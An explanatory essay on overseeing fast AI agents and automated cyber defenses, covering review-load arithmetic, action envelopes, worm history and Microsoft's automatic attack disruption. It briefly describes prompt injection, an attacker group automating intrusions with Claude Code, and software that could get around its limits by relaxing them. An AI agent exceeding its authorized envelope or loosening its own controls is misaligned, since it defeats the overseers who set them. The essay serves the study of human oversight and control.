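# Overseeing AI agents that act faster than people can review

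## When does an AI agent act too fast for people to review?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents among the typical actions. An agent fixing a bug may search a folder, open six files, edit two, run the tests, read the errors and edit again before the person who asked for the fix has anything to look at.

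Some of these actions can do damage because they delete files, spend money or change a system that other people depend on. The obvious safeguard is per-action approval, in which the software shows a person each action before taking it and proceeds only if the person agrees. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default at the start of 2026. Later that year, Anthropic changed the default on four of its subscription plans to a setting in which software decides which commands to block, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

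Approving each action works only if a person has enough time to judge it. Cyber defense ran into this limit early. Autonomous cyber defense software detects an attack on a network and acts against it without a person approving each action. In a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed that such software loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step. Defenders therefore turned to other safeguards. How well those worked, and whether they would also work for agents that write code and run errands online, depends first on what "too fast" means.

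Three phrases describe the person's role. A person *in the loop* approves each action. A person *on the loop* supervises and can stop the system, but the system does not wait for approval. A person *out of the loop* learns of the system's actions only afterwards, if at all. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for automating security work, argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether the speaker means in the loop or on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the older phrase "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes grave actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. Some definitions of an agent now include the absence of approval. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026),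 in *Law at the Speed of AI*, define an AI agent as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action".

As users gain experience, they also move from approving an agent's actions (in the loop) to monitoring it and stepping in when needed (on the loop). Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its stop.

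### An action that cannot wait

Sometimes a single action is useful only if it comes before a person could have judged it. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

$$\text{time-criticality} = \frac{\text{decision window}}{\text{time a competent person needs to review}}$$

The decision window is the time within which an action must be taken to be useful. Suppose a program is copying a customer database out of a company and will finish in 40 seconds, but an analyst needs four minutes to work out whether this is a theft or a scheduled backup. The decision window is then one sixth of the review time, and an approval to disconnect the machine would arrive 200 seconds after the data had gone. Hiring more analysts would not help, because a hundred of them looking at the same alert would still need about four minutes.

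Review time should be measured as the time a competent person needs to learn enough to say no. Anyone can click "approve" in one second, so a ratio computed from clicking time would look misleadingly good. In practice, review time should also include the time it takes somebody to notice the request, which may be most of the total at three in the morning.

The window depends on the outside world more than on the agent. An agent that drafts an email in half a second can leave it in the outbox until Monday, and a code change can usually sit in a queue overnight. Even in cyber defense the window is not always short: CSET points out that large file transfers take time and that automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection, so some tasks can stay at human speed. Ghanem's examples of decisions that cannot are slowing a burst of automated login attempts, diverting a flood of junk traffic,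 and isolating a computer that is sending data out. When the ratio falls below one, approval is simply not available. The organization can let the machine act within limits that a person set beforehand, or it can decline to automate the action. (Ghanem calls this "high" time-criticality, although the ratio as defined is then low.)

### Actions that could wait, but are too many

The other difficulty arises even when every single action could wait an hour. It is a matter of arithmetic:

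$$\text{reviewers kept busy} = \text{actions per second} \times \text{seconds per review}$$

Twenty agents that each act once every 10 seconds produce two actions per second. If reviewing one action properly takes 30 seconds, keeping up requires 2 × 30 = 60 reviewers working without breaks, or three for every agent.

That figure assumes that the agents keep working while a person reviews their last request. If each agent instead stops and waits, it completes one action every 40 seconds, and the twenty of them need only 15 reviewers but produce only a quarter as much. A single reviewer could still approve everything if the twenty agents together took only one action every 30 seconds, a sixtieth of their original pace. Waiting therefore solves this problem, but it removes most of the benefit of using the agents, and it never helps when the decision window is short.

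*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the same constraint for institutions that must review whatever people send them, such as patent offices and scientific journals. The number of submissions multiplied by the review time per item must not exceed the reviewers' capacity (V × L ≤ C). When it does, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and more errors go undetected. Three reviewers facing the twenty agents at full pace would have 1.5 seconds per action. Naito cites evidence that under milder pressure, patent examiners with fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, which were less often valid.

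An organization can decide how to handle excess review work before reviewers start to rush. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding people. It also allows automated policy to handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that fewer requests reach a person.

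That last measure has by far the largest effect on the result. If only one action in fifty goes to review, the twenty agents generate 0.04 requests per second, which keeps 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 reviewers busy. One person would fall behind, because 144 requests arrive each hour and one person can handle only 120. After an eight-hour day, 192 requests would be queued, and the newest would wait more than an hour and a half. Two people could keep up and would be busy 60% of the time.

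If the person sees one action in fifty, chosen at random, 98% of the dangerous actions will go through unseen, so a rule or a model has to pick out the ones that matter. These may be few. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. If a rule could pick out exactly those, reviewing the twenty agents' actions would take half of one reviewer's time. This is an optimistic bound because a model classified the actions, Anthropic could not see the wider systems in which they took place, and reversible actions can also do harm. Sending people more actions can also increase the risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that escalating every action let more danger through than escalating about two thirds of them.

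The pace in the example is roughly realistic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction sets off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The agent also writes about 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to an earlier Anthropic study. Comparing an average with a median from another dataset is crude and probably overstates the pace, because a few very long turns raise the average number of actions. Still, reviewing ten actions at 30 seconds each would take five minutes, for roughly a minute of work. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for more than 45 minutes in early 2026.

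The 30-second figure is more of a guess. Approving a folder listing takes a moment, but reviewing a change to the code that checks passwords could take an hour, and the reviewer needs to know what the agent did in the previous twenty steps. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the agent's plans, tool calls and intermediate results appear faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that an approver has to hold the whole sequence in mind to judge any one step.

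Naito shows that if load grows at a compound rate while review capacity grows only linearly, load eventually exceeds capacity, and a one-off improvement delays that point by less than one might expect. With load growing 30% a year and capacity fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. By the same formula, if the number of agent actions doubles every year, growth cancels the fiftyfold saving from selective review in under six years. Naito's result concerns institutions that cannot control how much work arrives. A company that runs its own agents can, at least in principle, start fewer of them. The owner of a website or online service used by other people's agents is in a position much closer to that of the patent office.

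### Wiener's warning

In a December 1959 lecture, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, argued that people may not always be able to correct the machines they make. The lecture was published in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does. But just as a driver can notice a wall too late to avoid hitting it, people may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer change the result.

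Wiener argues that people supervising a machine need both a way to change its course and the information to know when to do so if they are to avert a disaster. He compares the lack of such information to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may be sound but send no signals about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. How useful a stop button is to a person on the loop therefore depends on how well that person understands what is happening. The machine does not have to be fast in absolute terms. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

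The conclusion is that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Anyone who has tried to write down exactly what they want from an assistant will doubt that this demand can be met in full. But it applies only to actions that are both fast and irrevocable, so it does not apply to an action that someone can undo an hour later, however fast it was.

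Blycha and colleagues apply the passage to present-day agents that carry out transactions with many parties within milliseconds. Because the responsible person cannot intervene during the transaction, Blycha and colleagues place the intervention earlier, when that person writes or approves the rules that the agent's actions must satisfy. They compare this to an investor who fixes in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The trade is still fairly the investor's own, even though it happens without the investor. They concede that these rules do not constrain anything the drafter failed to think of.

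### What can stand in for approval

Cyber defense has three substitutes for human review at the moment of action. An *action envelope* is the set of actions, with their limits, that an accountable person has authorized a system to take without asking. For instance, it might let the system disconnect any office laptop for up to an hour, but never a server. A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts which files, networks and systems a program can reach, so that people can test it or let it work without its mistakes spreading. A *post-hoc audit* is a review of recorded actions after the system has carried them out.

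Ghanem's framework pairs later audits with an envelope of actions that an AI agent may take without prior approval. These actions should be reversible on a timescale the organization can tolerate. The agent takes them at machine speed, and they are audited afterward. Actions outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if an action cannot wait, the agent may not take it.

The decision window does not limit an audit, since the auditor can take all week over a single action. But reading one action in fifty afterwards still occupies 1.2 people, the same number as approving one in fifty beforehand, and the action has already had its effect by the time the auditor reads it.

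## Why were cyber defense systems allowed to act without asking?

Around 2000, software that spotted a break-in usually only alerted an administrator, who read the logs, worked out what had happened and decided what to do. An alert could go unread overnight or over a weekend. The case for letting software respond by itself began with attempts to estimate how much harm that delay caused.

In *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences* (1999), the computer scientist Fred Cohen ran millions of simulated attacks, varying the defender's strength and reaction time, among other things. *Operational Characteristics of an Automated Intrusion Response System* (Papadaki, Furnell and colleagues, 2003) gives the results for skilled attackers. They succeeded 80% of the time when the response came 10 hours after detection, and 95% of the time when it came after 20 hours. At 30 hours they always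 succeeded, however skilled the administrator. When a skilled administrator responded instantly, the attackers' chances fell to almost zero.

These numbers come from a model, and the delays are long. They are a good reason not to leave alerts unanswered over a weekend, but a weaker reason to let systems act without asking. A company could have dealt with much of the problem by paying for a night shift. With no figure between zero and ten hours, it is hard to tell whether a person who answered within 20 minutes would have done nearly as well as a machine.

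### Slammer and the limits of a night shift

The Slammer worm spread so fast on Saturday, January 25, 2003, that having staff on duty overnight would not have helped. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help, and this one used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the outbreak from the traffic that reached several monitored parts of the Internet. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, so it grew about elevenfold in the time a reviewer would have needed to read one alert, if reading it took 30 seconds. Within ten minutes, Slammer had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

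Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, had doubled its infections only about every 37 minutes. It had to wait for each target machine to respond before sending its code. Slammer fit in a single packet and needed no response, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed.

People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the kind of traffic Slammer used. This relieved the congestion that had contributed to canceled flights and cash machine failures, but it did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that worm defenses "need to be automatic".

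Moore, Shannon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had already worked out in *Internet Quarantine* how quickly an automatic defense would have to react. They simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable machines and compared two ways of stopping it. Blacklisting refuses all traffic from a machine known to be infected. Content filtering recognizes the worm's own code, so one description of it blocks every copy. They counted a defense as fully effective if it kept the infection to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95 of 100 outbreaks. To achieve this, blacklisting had to react in less than 20 minutes and content filtering in less than two hours.

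A short calculation explains the 20 minutes. The worm tries addresses at random, and there are 2³² of them (about 4.3 billion), so before the defense cuts it off, an infected machine finds on average

$$\text{new victims} = \frac{r \times N \times R}{2^{32}}$$

where r is the number of addresses it tries per second, N the number of vulnerable machines and R the reaction time in seconds. With r = 10, N = 360,000 and R = 1,200 seconds, the answer is almost exactly one. If the defense is any faster, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

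Early in Slammer's spread, an infected machine found a new victim about every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 20 minutes for Code Red. Scaling both Code Red deadlines by that ratio gives about 8.5 seconds for blacklisting and a little under a minute for content filtering. These estimates are rough, but no plausible correction would give a person who has to be woken up enough time to act. Even Code Red's two-hour deadline was too short to expect people to meet. In the quarantine study, Moore and colleagues concluded from the real outbreak that administrators could not routinely intervene within 24 hours.

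Cyber defense systems were allowed to respond automatically partly because people were slow to install fixes. Microsoft had released a fix for the Slammer flaw the year before the attack, and machines that had it were immune. But after Code Red struck, most of the affected machines took sixteen days to get their fix, and thousands still lacked it six weeks later.

Reacting quickly was also not enough to contain a worm. The deadlines above assume that every machine on the Internet takes part in the defense and is notified of each infection at the same moment. When the simulation had only the 100 best-connected Internet providers filtering traffic, a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still reached at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, even if the providers reacted in under a second. The worm spread through the fraction of a percent of paths between networks that the providers missed.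 Some worms might leave no time for any reaction. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 simulation by Stuart Staniford and colleagues in which a worm that carried a list of its targets reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

### Intruders inside one network

A person breaking into a single company usually lands on one machine, perhaps a receptionist's laptop, and has to move from there towards something valuable. Security companies call the time between the break-in and the first such move *breakout time*. A defender who responds within that time may only have to cut off one machine, rather than having to find out how many the intruder has reached.

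CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. It called this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another case the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. If an analyst saw an alert immediately and needed four minutes to judge it, they would finish well before the average intruder moved to another system. In the fastest case, they would barely have time to open the alert. The average therefore supports having people on call at all hours, and only the fast cases require a machine to act alone.

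CrowdStrike sells automatic protection, so it benefits if customers conclude that people are too slow. Its figures also come from intrusions that its own staff tracked, and the mix of intrusions can change from year to year. Data from other companies, which also sell security services, suggest less urgency. Sophos concluded from 232 of its incident cases that attackers' urgency is not necessarily an emergency for defenders. Redfox Security cites 2025 figures from the incident response firm Mandiant showing that intruders had been inside for a median of 10 days when victims discovered them unaided, and 26 days when an outsider alerted the victims.

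Those medians measure something different from what CrowdStrike measured, so the two don't conflict. But they show a limit on what automatic response can achieve, because a fast response helps only where detection is also fast. Software that isolates a machine one second after the alarm does little good if the alarm comes on the tenth day of an intrusion.

Attack speed was already a problem for defenders, and AI may now be increasing the number of attacks too. According to Just Security, Anthropic assessed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90% of an operation against roughly thirty targets. Even if such intrusions were no faster than human ones, attackers who need fewer people per target can run more of them at once, and defenders' analysts would have more to handle.

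### When to act on an uncertain alarm

Fast attacks do not by themselves justify automatic response, because the alarm may be false. Suppose the software can either disconnect a machine at once or wait for a person to check. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, D the damage that waiting adds if the attack is real, and C the cost of disconnecting the machine for nothing. Waiting then costs pD on average, and acting costs (1 − p)C. Acting at once is cheaper when

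$$pD > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

Suppose acting on a false alarm costs $5,000. If waiting for approval during a real attack would add $100,000 of damage, the software should act on any alarm with more than about a 5% chance of being true. If the attack is slow and waiting would add only $2,000, the threshold rises to about 71%.

The arithmetic supports acting on a 5% chance of an attack, even though it sounds reckless. Exactly at the threshold, twenty of every twenty-one disconnections are mistakes, and together they cost $100,000, the same amount the one correct disconnection saves. The difficulty is that staff notice all twenty mistaken interruptions but may see no sign of the attack that failed.

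Papadaki and colleagues report that even where products offered automatic countermeasures, administrators did not trust them, mainly because a false trigger could do harm. An administrator's main task is to keep the system running, so administrators judge software harshly if it causes a mistaken shutdown. In *Classifying and Responding to Network Intrusions*, Papadaki (2004) found that the same mistrust was holding back adoption, although the need for automatic response was by then evident.

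Some of the mistrust was justified, because p, the chance that an alarm is true, is easy to overestimate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a million events contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 99 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms. That makes p about 1%, too low for automatic action even when waiting would cost $100,000.

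A defender can reach the threshold by collecting better evidence, which raises p, or lower it by choosing a milder response, which reduces C. Asking a user to log in again might cost $20 if the alarm is false. If D is $2,000 and the login request would stop an intruder just as well, the threshold falls from 71% to 1%.

Papadaki and colleagues built a prototype along these lines. It chose a response based on the detector's confidence, the importance of the machine and the privileges of the account involved. For a doubtful alarm on a machine the business depended on, it chose the response with the least impact, but if the same alarm came during a series of attacks, it could choose a harsher one. They tested the prototype on alerts they generated themselves from a console, which showed that such a policy can run but not how often it would be right.

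The rule counts the harm from a response only when the alarm is false, but some responses also do harm during a real attack. Slammer was easy to block because its traffic used a port, or numbered channel, that few critical services needed. If it had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm, according to the Slammer study. In such a case the defender has to subtract the harm done by the response from D, and if nothing is left, the response isn't justified even when the attack is certain.

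### Attacks that leave time for a person

D also depends on how much an attacker can do before a person answers, which for many attacks is not much. CSET and the Alan Turing Institute would therefore use autonomy mainly where speed is the limiting factor. They note that some attackers move slowly to stay hidden, and suggest that a defender under attack could slow its own network or switch to fully manual operation so that people can keep up.

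Slowing the attacker is an old idea. In the quarantine study, Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how quickly each computer may open connections to machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate use. Even at a tenth of its speed, Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds, giving software more time to respond but hardly helping people. The same slowdown could matter much more against a human intruder, since it would lengthen the average breakout from 29 minutes to almost five hours. Sophos also recommends adding friction to slow fast attacks.

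A case from Ukraine can be used to argue for or against letting cyber defenses act without approval. On the eve of the Russian invasion in February 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, a program that deletes software a computer needs to start up. Within hours, engineers had analyzed it and published a way to detect it, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later. CSET uses the case to argue that detection is of little use unless action follows. Only an automatic response could have come in time for the machines wrecked in the first minutes. But a month is long enough for people to act, so for the later victims, installing a known protection probably mattered more than removing an approval step.

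### What counts as autonomous

CSET's report, based on research done between November 2022 and January 2023, found no autonomous cyber defense system in operational use, even though products had been blocking attacks without asking for years. *Intrusion Response Systems* (Foo, Glause and colleagues, 2008) describes antivirus programs that deny access to an infected file and a tool called Snort Inline that discards network traffic matching a rule. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption later applied similar blocking to whole machines and accounts.

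CSET reached its finding because it used a stricter definition. A system qualified only if it could "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action" from its own understanding of the situation. It had to harden a network in advance, detect attacks, respond and recover without people directly assigning it those tasks. The experts CSET interviewed also expected such a system to adapt to new conditions and make high-stakes decisions without prior approval, but only inside its own organization's network and within authorized bounds. CSET did not consider even the techniques in DARPA's 2016 contest between automatic hacking systems particularly autonomous, because people had prescribed most of them.

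Foo and colleagues class Snort Inline with systems that basically use a look-up table, in which people have decided beforehand which response goes with which alert. The software acts instantly but does not devise its own responses. Such tables work well where people can list the likely attacks in advance, but badly where new services and flaws keep appearing. In 2008, most intrusion response was still manual.

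The two findings are therefore compatible. Defenders had allowed software to take particular actions without asking long before anyone had a system that could be left to defend a network by its own judgment. The evidence from Slammer supports only permission for particular actions, because blocking one kind of traffic within a minute requires speed and a good rule but very little understanding.

CSET's finding is almost four years old, and progress since then has been uneven. Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025) describes a British military research program aiming for "Full Auto" defense. As it entered its final year, the program was still working towards a concept demonstrator, but several of its concepts were ready to support human defenders. In 2026 the British government announced Cyber Shield, a plan for AI agents that repair flaws in critical infrastructure at machine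 speed. One critic quoted by CPO Magazine objected that defenders waiting for something to deploy "will keep waiting", and that an agent cannot fix a system nobody knows exists. In its cyber strategy, the US government also promises rapid adoption of AI agents for network defense.

Governments have also been cautious. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), warned in July that AI agents with access to an organization's systems can expose it to prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text planted in material it reads, and to failures that cascade across systems. The warning applies especially to defensive agents, which need broad access to do their job.

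The largest claim of actual use comes from Lumu, a security firm that sells the software. According to BriefGlance's *Lumu's AI Agent Takes the Helm in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2026), Lumu says its software has carried out 7.2 million investigations and repairs from start to finish since 2024. The software reportedly resolved 45.3% of confirmed compromises on its own. If the figures are right, the software does far more than a look-up table on a single machine, although investigation and repair are only part of what CSET's definition covers. The figures describe only the benefits, and to apply the act-or-wait rule, a customer would also need to know how often the software cut off something harmless and how much harm that did.

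## How does an action envelope authorized in advance work?

A person can apply the act-or-wait rule before any alarm occurs. They estimate the harm from acting and from waiting, then write down the conditions under which software may disconnect a machine without asking anyone. These conditions, usually a page of settings, are called an action envelope. One judgment about a class of actions then covers thousands of actions that nobody reviews individually, so an error in that judgment recurs every time the conditions are met.

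### What an envelope has to specify

An earlier example let a system disconnect any office laptop for up to an hour, but never a server. That rule specifies the action, its scope and its time limit. A usable envelope also needs a trigger, a rate limit and an instruction for everything else. For example, the system could be told to disconnect an office laptop for up to an hour if two detectors report ransomware on it, to disconnect no more than 20 laptops in any hour, and to ask the analyst on duty about anything further.

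The rate and time limits together cap the damage from a faulty trigger:

$$\text{machines offline at once} \le \text{disconnections per hour} \times \text{hours each one lasts}$$

Here the cap is 20 laptops, so if a bad update made the detectors flag all 2,000 in a company, only 1% would go offline. With the time limit alone, all 2,000 could go offline at nine o'clock and, if the detectors kept firing, again at ten.

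In a real outbreak, the cap delays the response just when automatic action would be most useful, because the 21st infected laptop stays connected until somebody approves its disconnection. Whoever sets the cap has to weigh the risk of a broken detector disconnecting healthy laptops against the risk of a fast worm spreading, without knowing which will happen first. One option is to authorize a second, wider envelope in advance for emergencies. CSET recommends matching the authority of autonomous defenses to the risk of the decisions they make, and adds that the thresholds may vary with the threat.

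In Ghanem's scheme, an *accountable owner* sets the envelope. This is a named person who answers for the results and is outside the team that builds or operates the models. A *supervisor* tunes the envelope within the owner's policy, monitors the system, can stop it, and later checks a sample of its actions. Neither approves individual actions. Ghanem also always reserves some decisions for people, including changing the envelope, disabling a control, and retraining a detection model. Without that rule, software could get around any limit by relaxing it first.

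### Making mistakes cheap

Two early designs made automatic response tolerable by choosing responses that did little harm when wrong. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, argued that nobody could eliminate false alarms, because legitimate users keep doing new things and installing software changes what is normal. The same action can also be innocent or hostile depending on who takes it. For example, an administrator and an intruder might make the same edit to a configuration file.

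Their system, pH, watched the requests that each program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It learned which requests normally come shortly before which others, then counted how many of a program's last 128 requests broke the pattern. Once there was at least one such anomaly, it delayed every request. With n anomalies, at the setting used in the tests, the delay was

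$$\text{delay per request} = 0.04 \text{ seconds} \times 2^{n}$$

One anomaly delays each of the program's requests by 0.08 seconds, which a user would hardly notice. Ten delay each request by 41 seconds, which for most purposes stops the program. Because the delay grows with the number of anomalies, nobody has to decide when suspicion becomes certainty. In most cases the program also returns to full speed on its own once the anomalous requests drop out of the last 128.

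Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that each gave an intruder full control of the machine. Delays alone stopped one of them, an exploit of the mail program sendmail, which produced 47 anomalies in a single process and delays of at least two hours. The other two attacks went through the remote login program and produced only four or five anomalies each. Because pH responds in proportion to the evidence, its delays were short and the intruder still got in, on a sluggish connection. pH could stop those two attacks by refusing to let a suspicious program start another one, but this blunter response did nothing against the sendmail attack.

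The delays sometimes disrupted legitimate users too. When Somayaji and Forrest ran pH on their own computers, it sometimes slowed a desktop clock or a battery monitor, which was a minor nuisance. But when it delayed the program that draws the screen, the user's whole session could freeze. They found they could mostly prevent this by letting pH learn that program's startup and shutdown first. They also warned that an attacker could trigger the delays on purpose.

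Matthew Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) applied delay to network connections. A worm contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, whereas an uninfected computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. Twycross and Williamson built a working version at Hewlett-Packard, described in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). The throttle keeps a list of the last five addresses a computer has contacted, and connections to those go through at once. A request for any other address joins a queue, unless the list has room for it. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, together with any others for the same address. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

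A worm that tries 20 new addresses a second adds about 19 requests to the queue each second, so it should fill the queue in a little over five seconds. In the tests it took 5.44 seconds. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through. A version designed for Slammer's kind of traffic stopped that worm in 0.02 seconds, before letting anything through.

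The same arithmetic suggests that a machine infected with Code Red would have had about one chance in a thousand of infecting another before the throttle shut it off. At 10 addresses a second, the queue would have filled in about 11 seconds, and roughly a dozen attempts would have escaped. An infected machine needed around 12,000 attempts to find one new victim.

Stopping a whole outbreak this way requires a throttle on nearly every machine. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm among 16 vulnerable machines, and without throttles it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With three quarters throttled, it infected only about half of the machines in the same time, and with all of them throttled it did not spread. A throttle restrains the machine it runs on but does not protect it, so the owner bears any inconvenience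 for the benefit of everyone else.

The throttle seems to have caused little inconvenience. The researchers who installed it on their own machines reported no slowdown, and when Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded office traffic through a simulated throttle, it mistook none of the traffic for a worm. They called these results preliminary. The limits reflect how people used networks at the time, so somebody has to keep adjusting them. A web page that draws on 30 different addresses would take about 25 seconds to finish loading behind this throttle, since five connections would pass at once and the rest would follow at one a second. The throttle also misses worms that try less than one new address a second, because they never fill the queue.

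### Why one alarm is not enough

A false alarm does far more harm when it cuts off a machine or disables an employee's account than when it delays a connection, and most alarms are false. Even if a detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example, only about 1% of its alarms are correct when attacks are also ten times rarer. With ten attacks among a million events a day, a detector that catches 99% of attacks raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

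Checking them all by hand at four minutes each would take 67 hours of work a day. At those odds, the act-or-wait rule still permits a delay of a few seconds, but not the $5,000 disconnection considered earlier.

A second detector that is equally accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would repeat only one of the 1,000 false alarms while confirming 9.8 of the 9.9 true ones. When both fire, the chance of a real attack is about 91%. With a third such detector, the chance would be above 99.9% when all three fire.

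It is hard to make detectors independent. An administrator who runs a script on 200 machines at midnight looks like an intruder in several ways at once, so every detector may raise an alarm for the same reason. If half of the harmless events that trigger the first detector also trigger the second, an alarm from both is correct only about 2% of the time. How different the pieces of evidence are matters more than how many there are.

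### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft sells an envelope of this kind as part of its Defender security software. According to Microsoft, the software first combines signals from devices, user accounts, email and online applications into one incident. It then identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls, and finally contains them. For example, it can block other machines from communicating with a suspicious device, isolate a device from the network, or suspend an account. A milder option leaves the account active but blocks its use on protected devices.

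Microsoft says it maintains a precision of at least 99% for such actions, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 detections that lead to containment are correct. At p = 99%, the act-or-wait rule favors acting unless a mistaken containment would do more than 99 times the damage that waiting would add.

The precision figure, however, covers only the cases in which the software acted, so a detector could reach 99% while missing most attacks. It is also an average over many customers, and a company with unusual habits could fare much worse. Microsoft grades the results itself, partly with machine learning and partly with expert review. If the grading relies on the same signals as the detector, both may be wrong in the same cases.

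New detectors first run in *audit mode*, recording what they would have done without doing it. Microsoft then gradually releases those that meet its standard. Even a perfect record must be about 300 detections long to support a claim of 99% precision with reasonable confidence, because a detector whose true precision was only 99% would still get 300 in a row right about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A single company might wait years to see a rare type of attack that often. A vendor that watches many companies can collect the cases much sooner, which is a good reason to let the vendor test the detectors.

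Microsoft has published a timeline of the newest action, device isolation, at the direct-selling company QNET. Two detection engines raised alarms at 09:23:20, after malicious code ran on a workstation. The software decided to isolate the workstation at 09:25:02, began 14 seconds later, and had it off the network at 09:25:28. The response took 128 seconds, including 102 seconds to decide. The software could have acted at once but spent most of that time gathering better evidence. The response would still have been fast enough to stop an average intruder, who takes 29 minutes to move to another machine, but too slow for the fastest case CrowdStrike recorded, which took 27 seconds.

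Microsoft reports no further malicious activity after the isolation. Microsoft, the seller, chose this one incident, and it can't show what would have happened if an analyst had taken four minutes to review the same alarm.

Several features limit the harm a mistaken isolation can do. Only workstations involved in the incident are isolated. The isolation ends automatically after a set period unless staff release the device sooner, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, which covered the preview in May 2026. The isolated machine stays connected to the security service, so analysts can keep examining it. Without that connection, someone would probably have to reconnect the machine to the network in person.

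An automatic expiry protects a company from a false alarm that nobody notices. But if the attack was real and nobody has dealt with it by the deadline, the machine comes back online with the intruder's software still on it. The right time limit therefore depends on how soon a person will look. A one-hour limit may suit a company with analysts on duty all night, but if the security staff come in at nine, it would let the intruder back in before they arrived.

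Staff can reverse any of the actions from the incident page. Microsoft advises them to finish their investigation first, because releasing a device too early could let the attacker resume. So the effects of a false alarm last until a person establishes that it was false, even though the reversal takes one click. Microsoft also warns of accidental reversals. Some companies run scripts to make sure every current employee's account is enabled, and such a script could reactivate an account that Defender had just disabled during an attack.

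Customers can change the envelope mainly by removing things from it. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt accounts, device groups and network addresses, but advises against it. The advice makes sense, because an exemption that protects a payroll account from false alarms also protects an intruder who has taken over that account. Customers can also set an automation level for each device group. Several levels labeled "Semi" require approval for some or all repairs, but according to Microsoft, attack disruption still acts without approval at the Semi level. An administrator could easily choose such a setting believing that a person would approve everything. Customers have to open a support case to turn attack disruption off completely.

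This differs considerably from Ghanem's idea of an accountable owner, because Microsoft chooses the triggers and most of the limits. A customer who never opens the settings page has still, in effect, authorized them. Microsoft has the advantage of seeing far more attacks than any customer does, but only the customer knows which machines its operations depend on, such as a workstation that runs the warehouse.

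### Which actions belong inside

Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much freedom software should have with a given action. Ghanem argues for the framework using other people's measurements and reports no new experiment. Nobody has yet shown that organizations using it suffer fewer attacks or outages.

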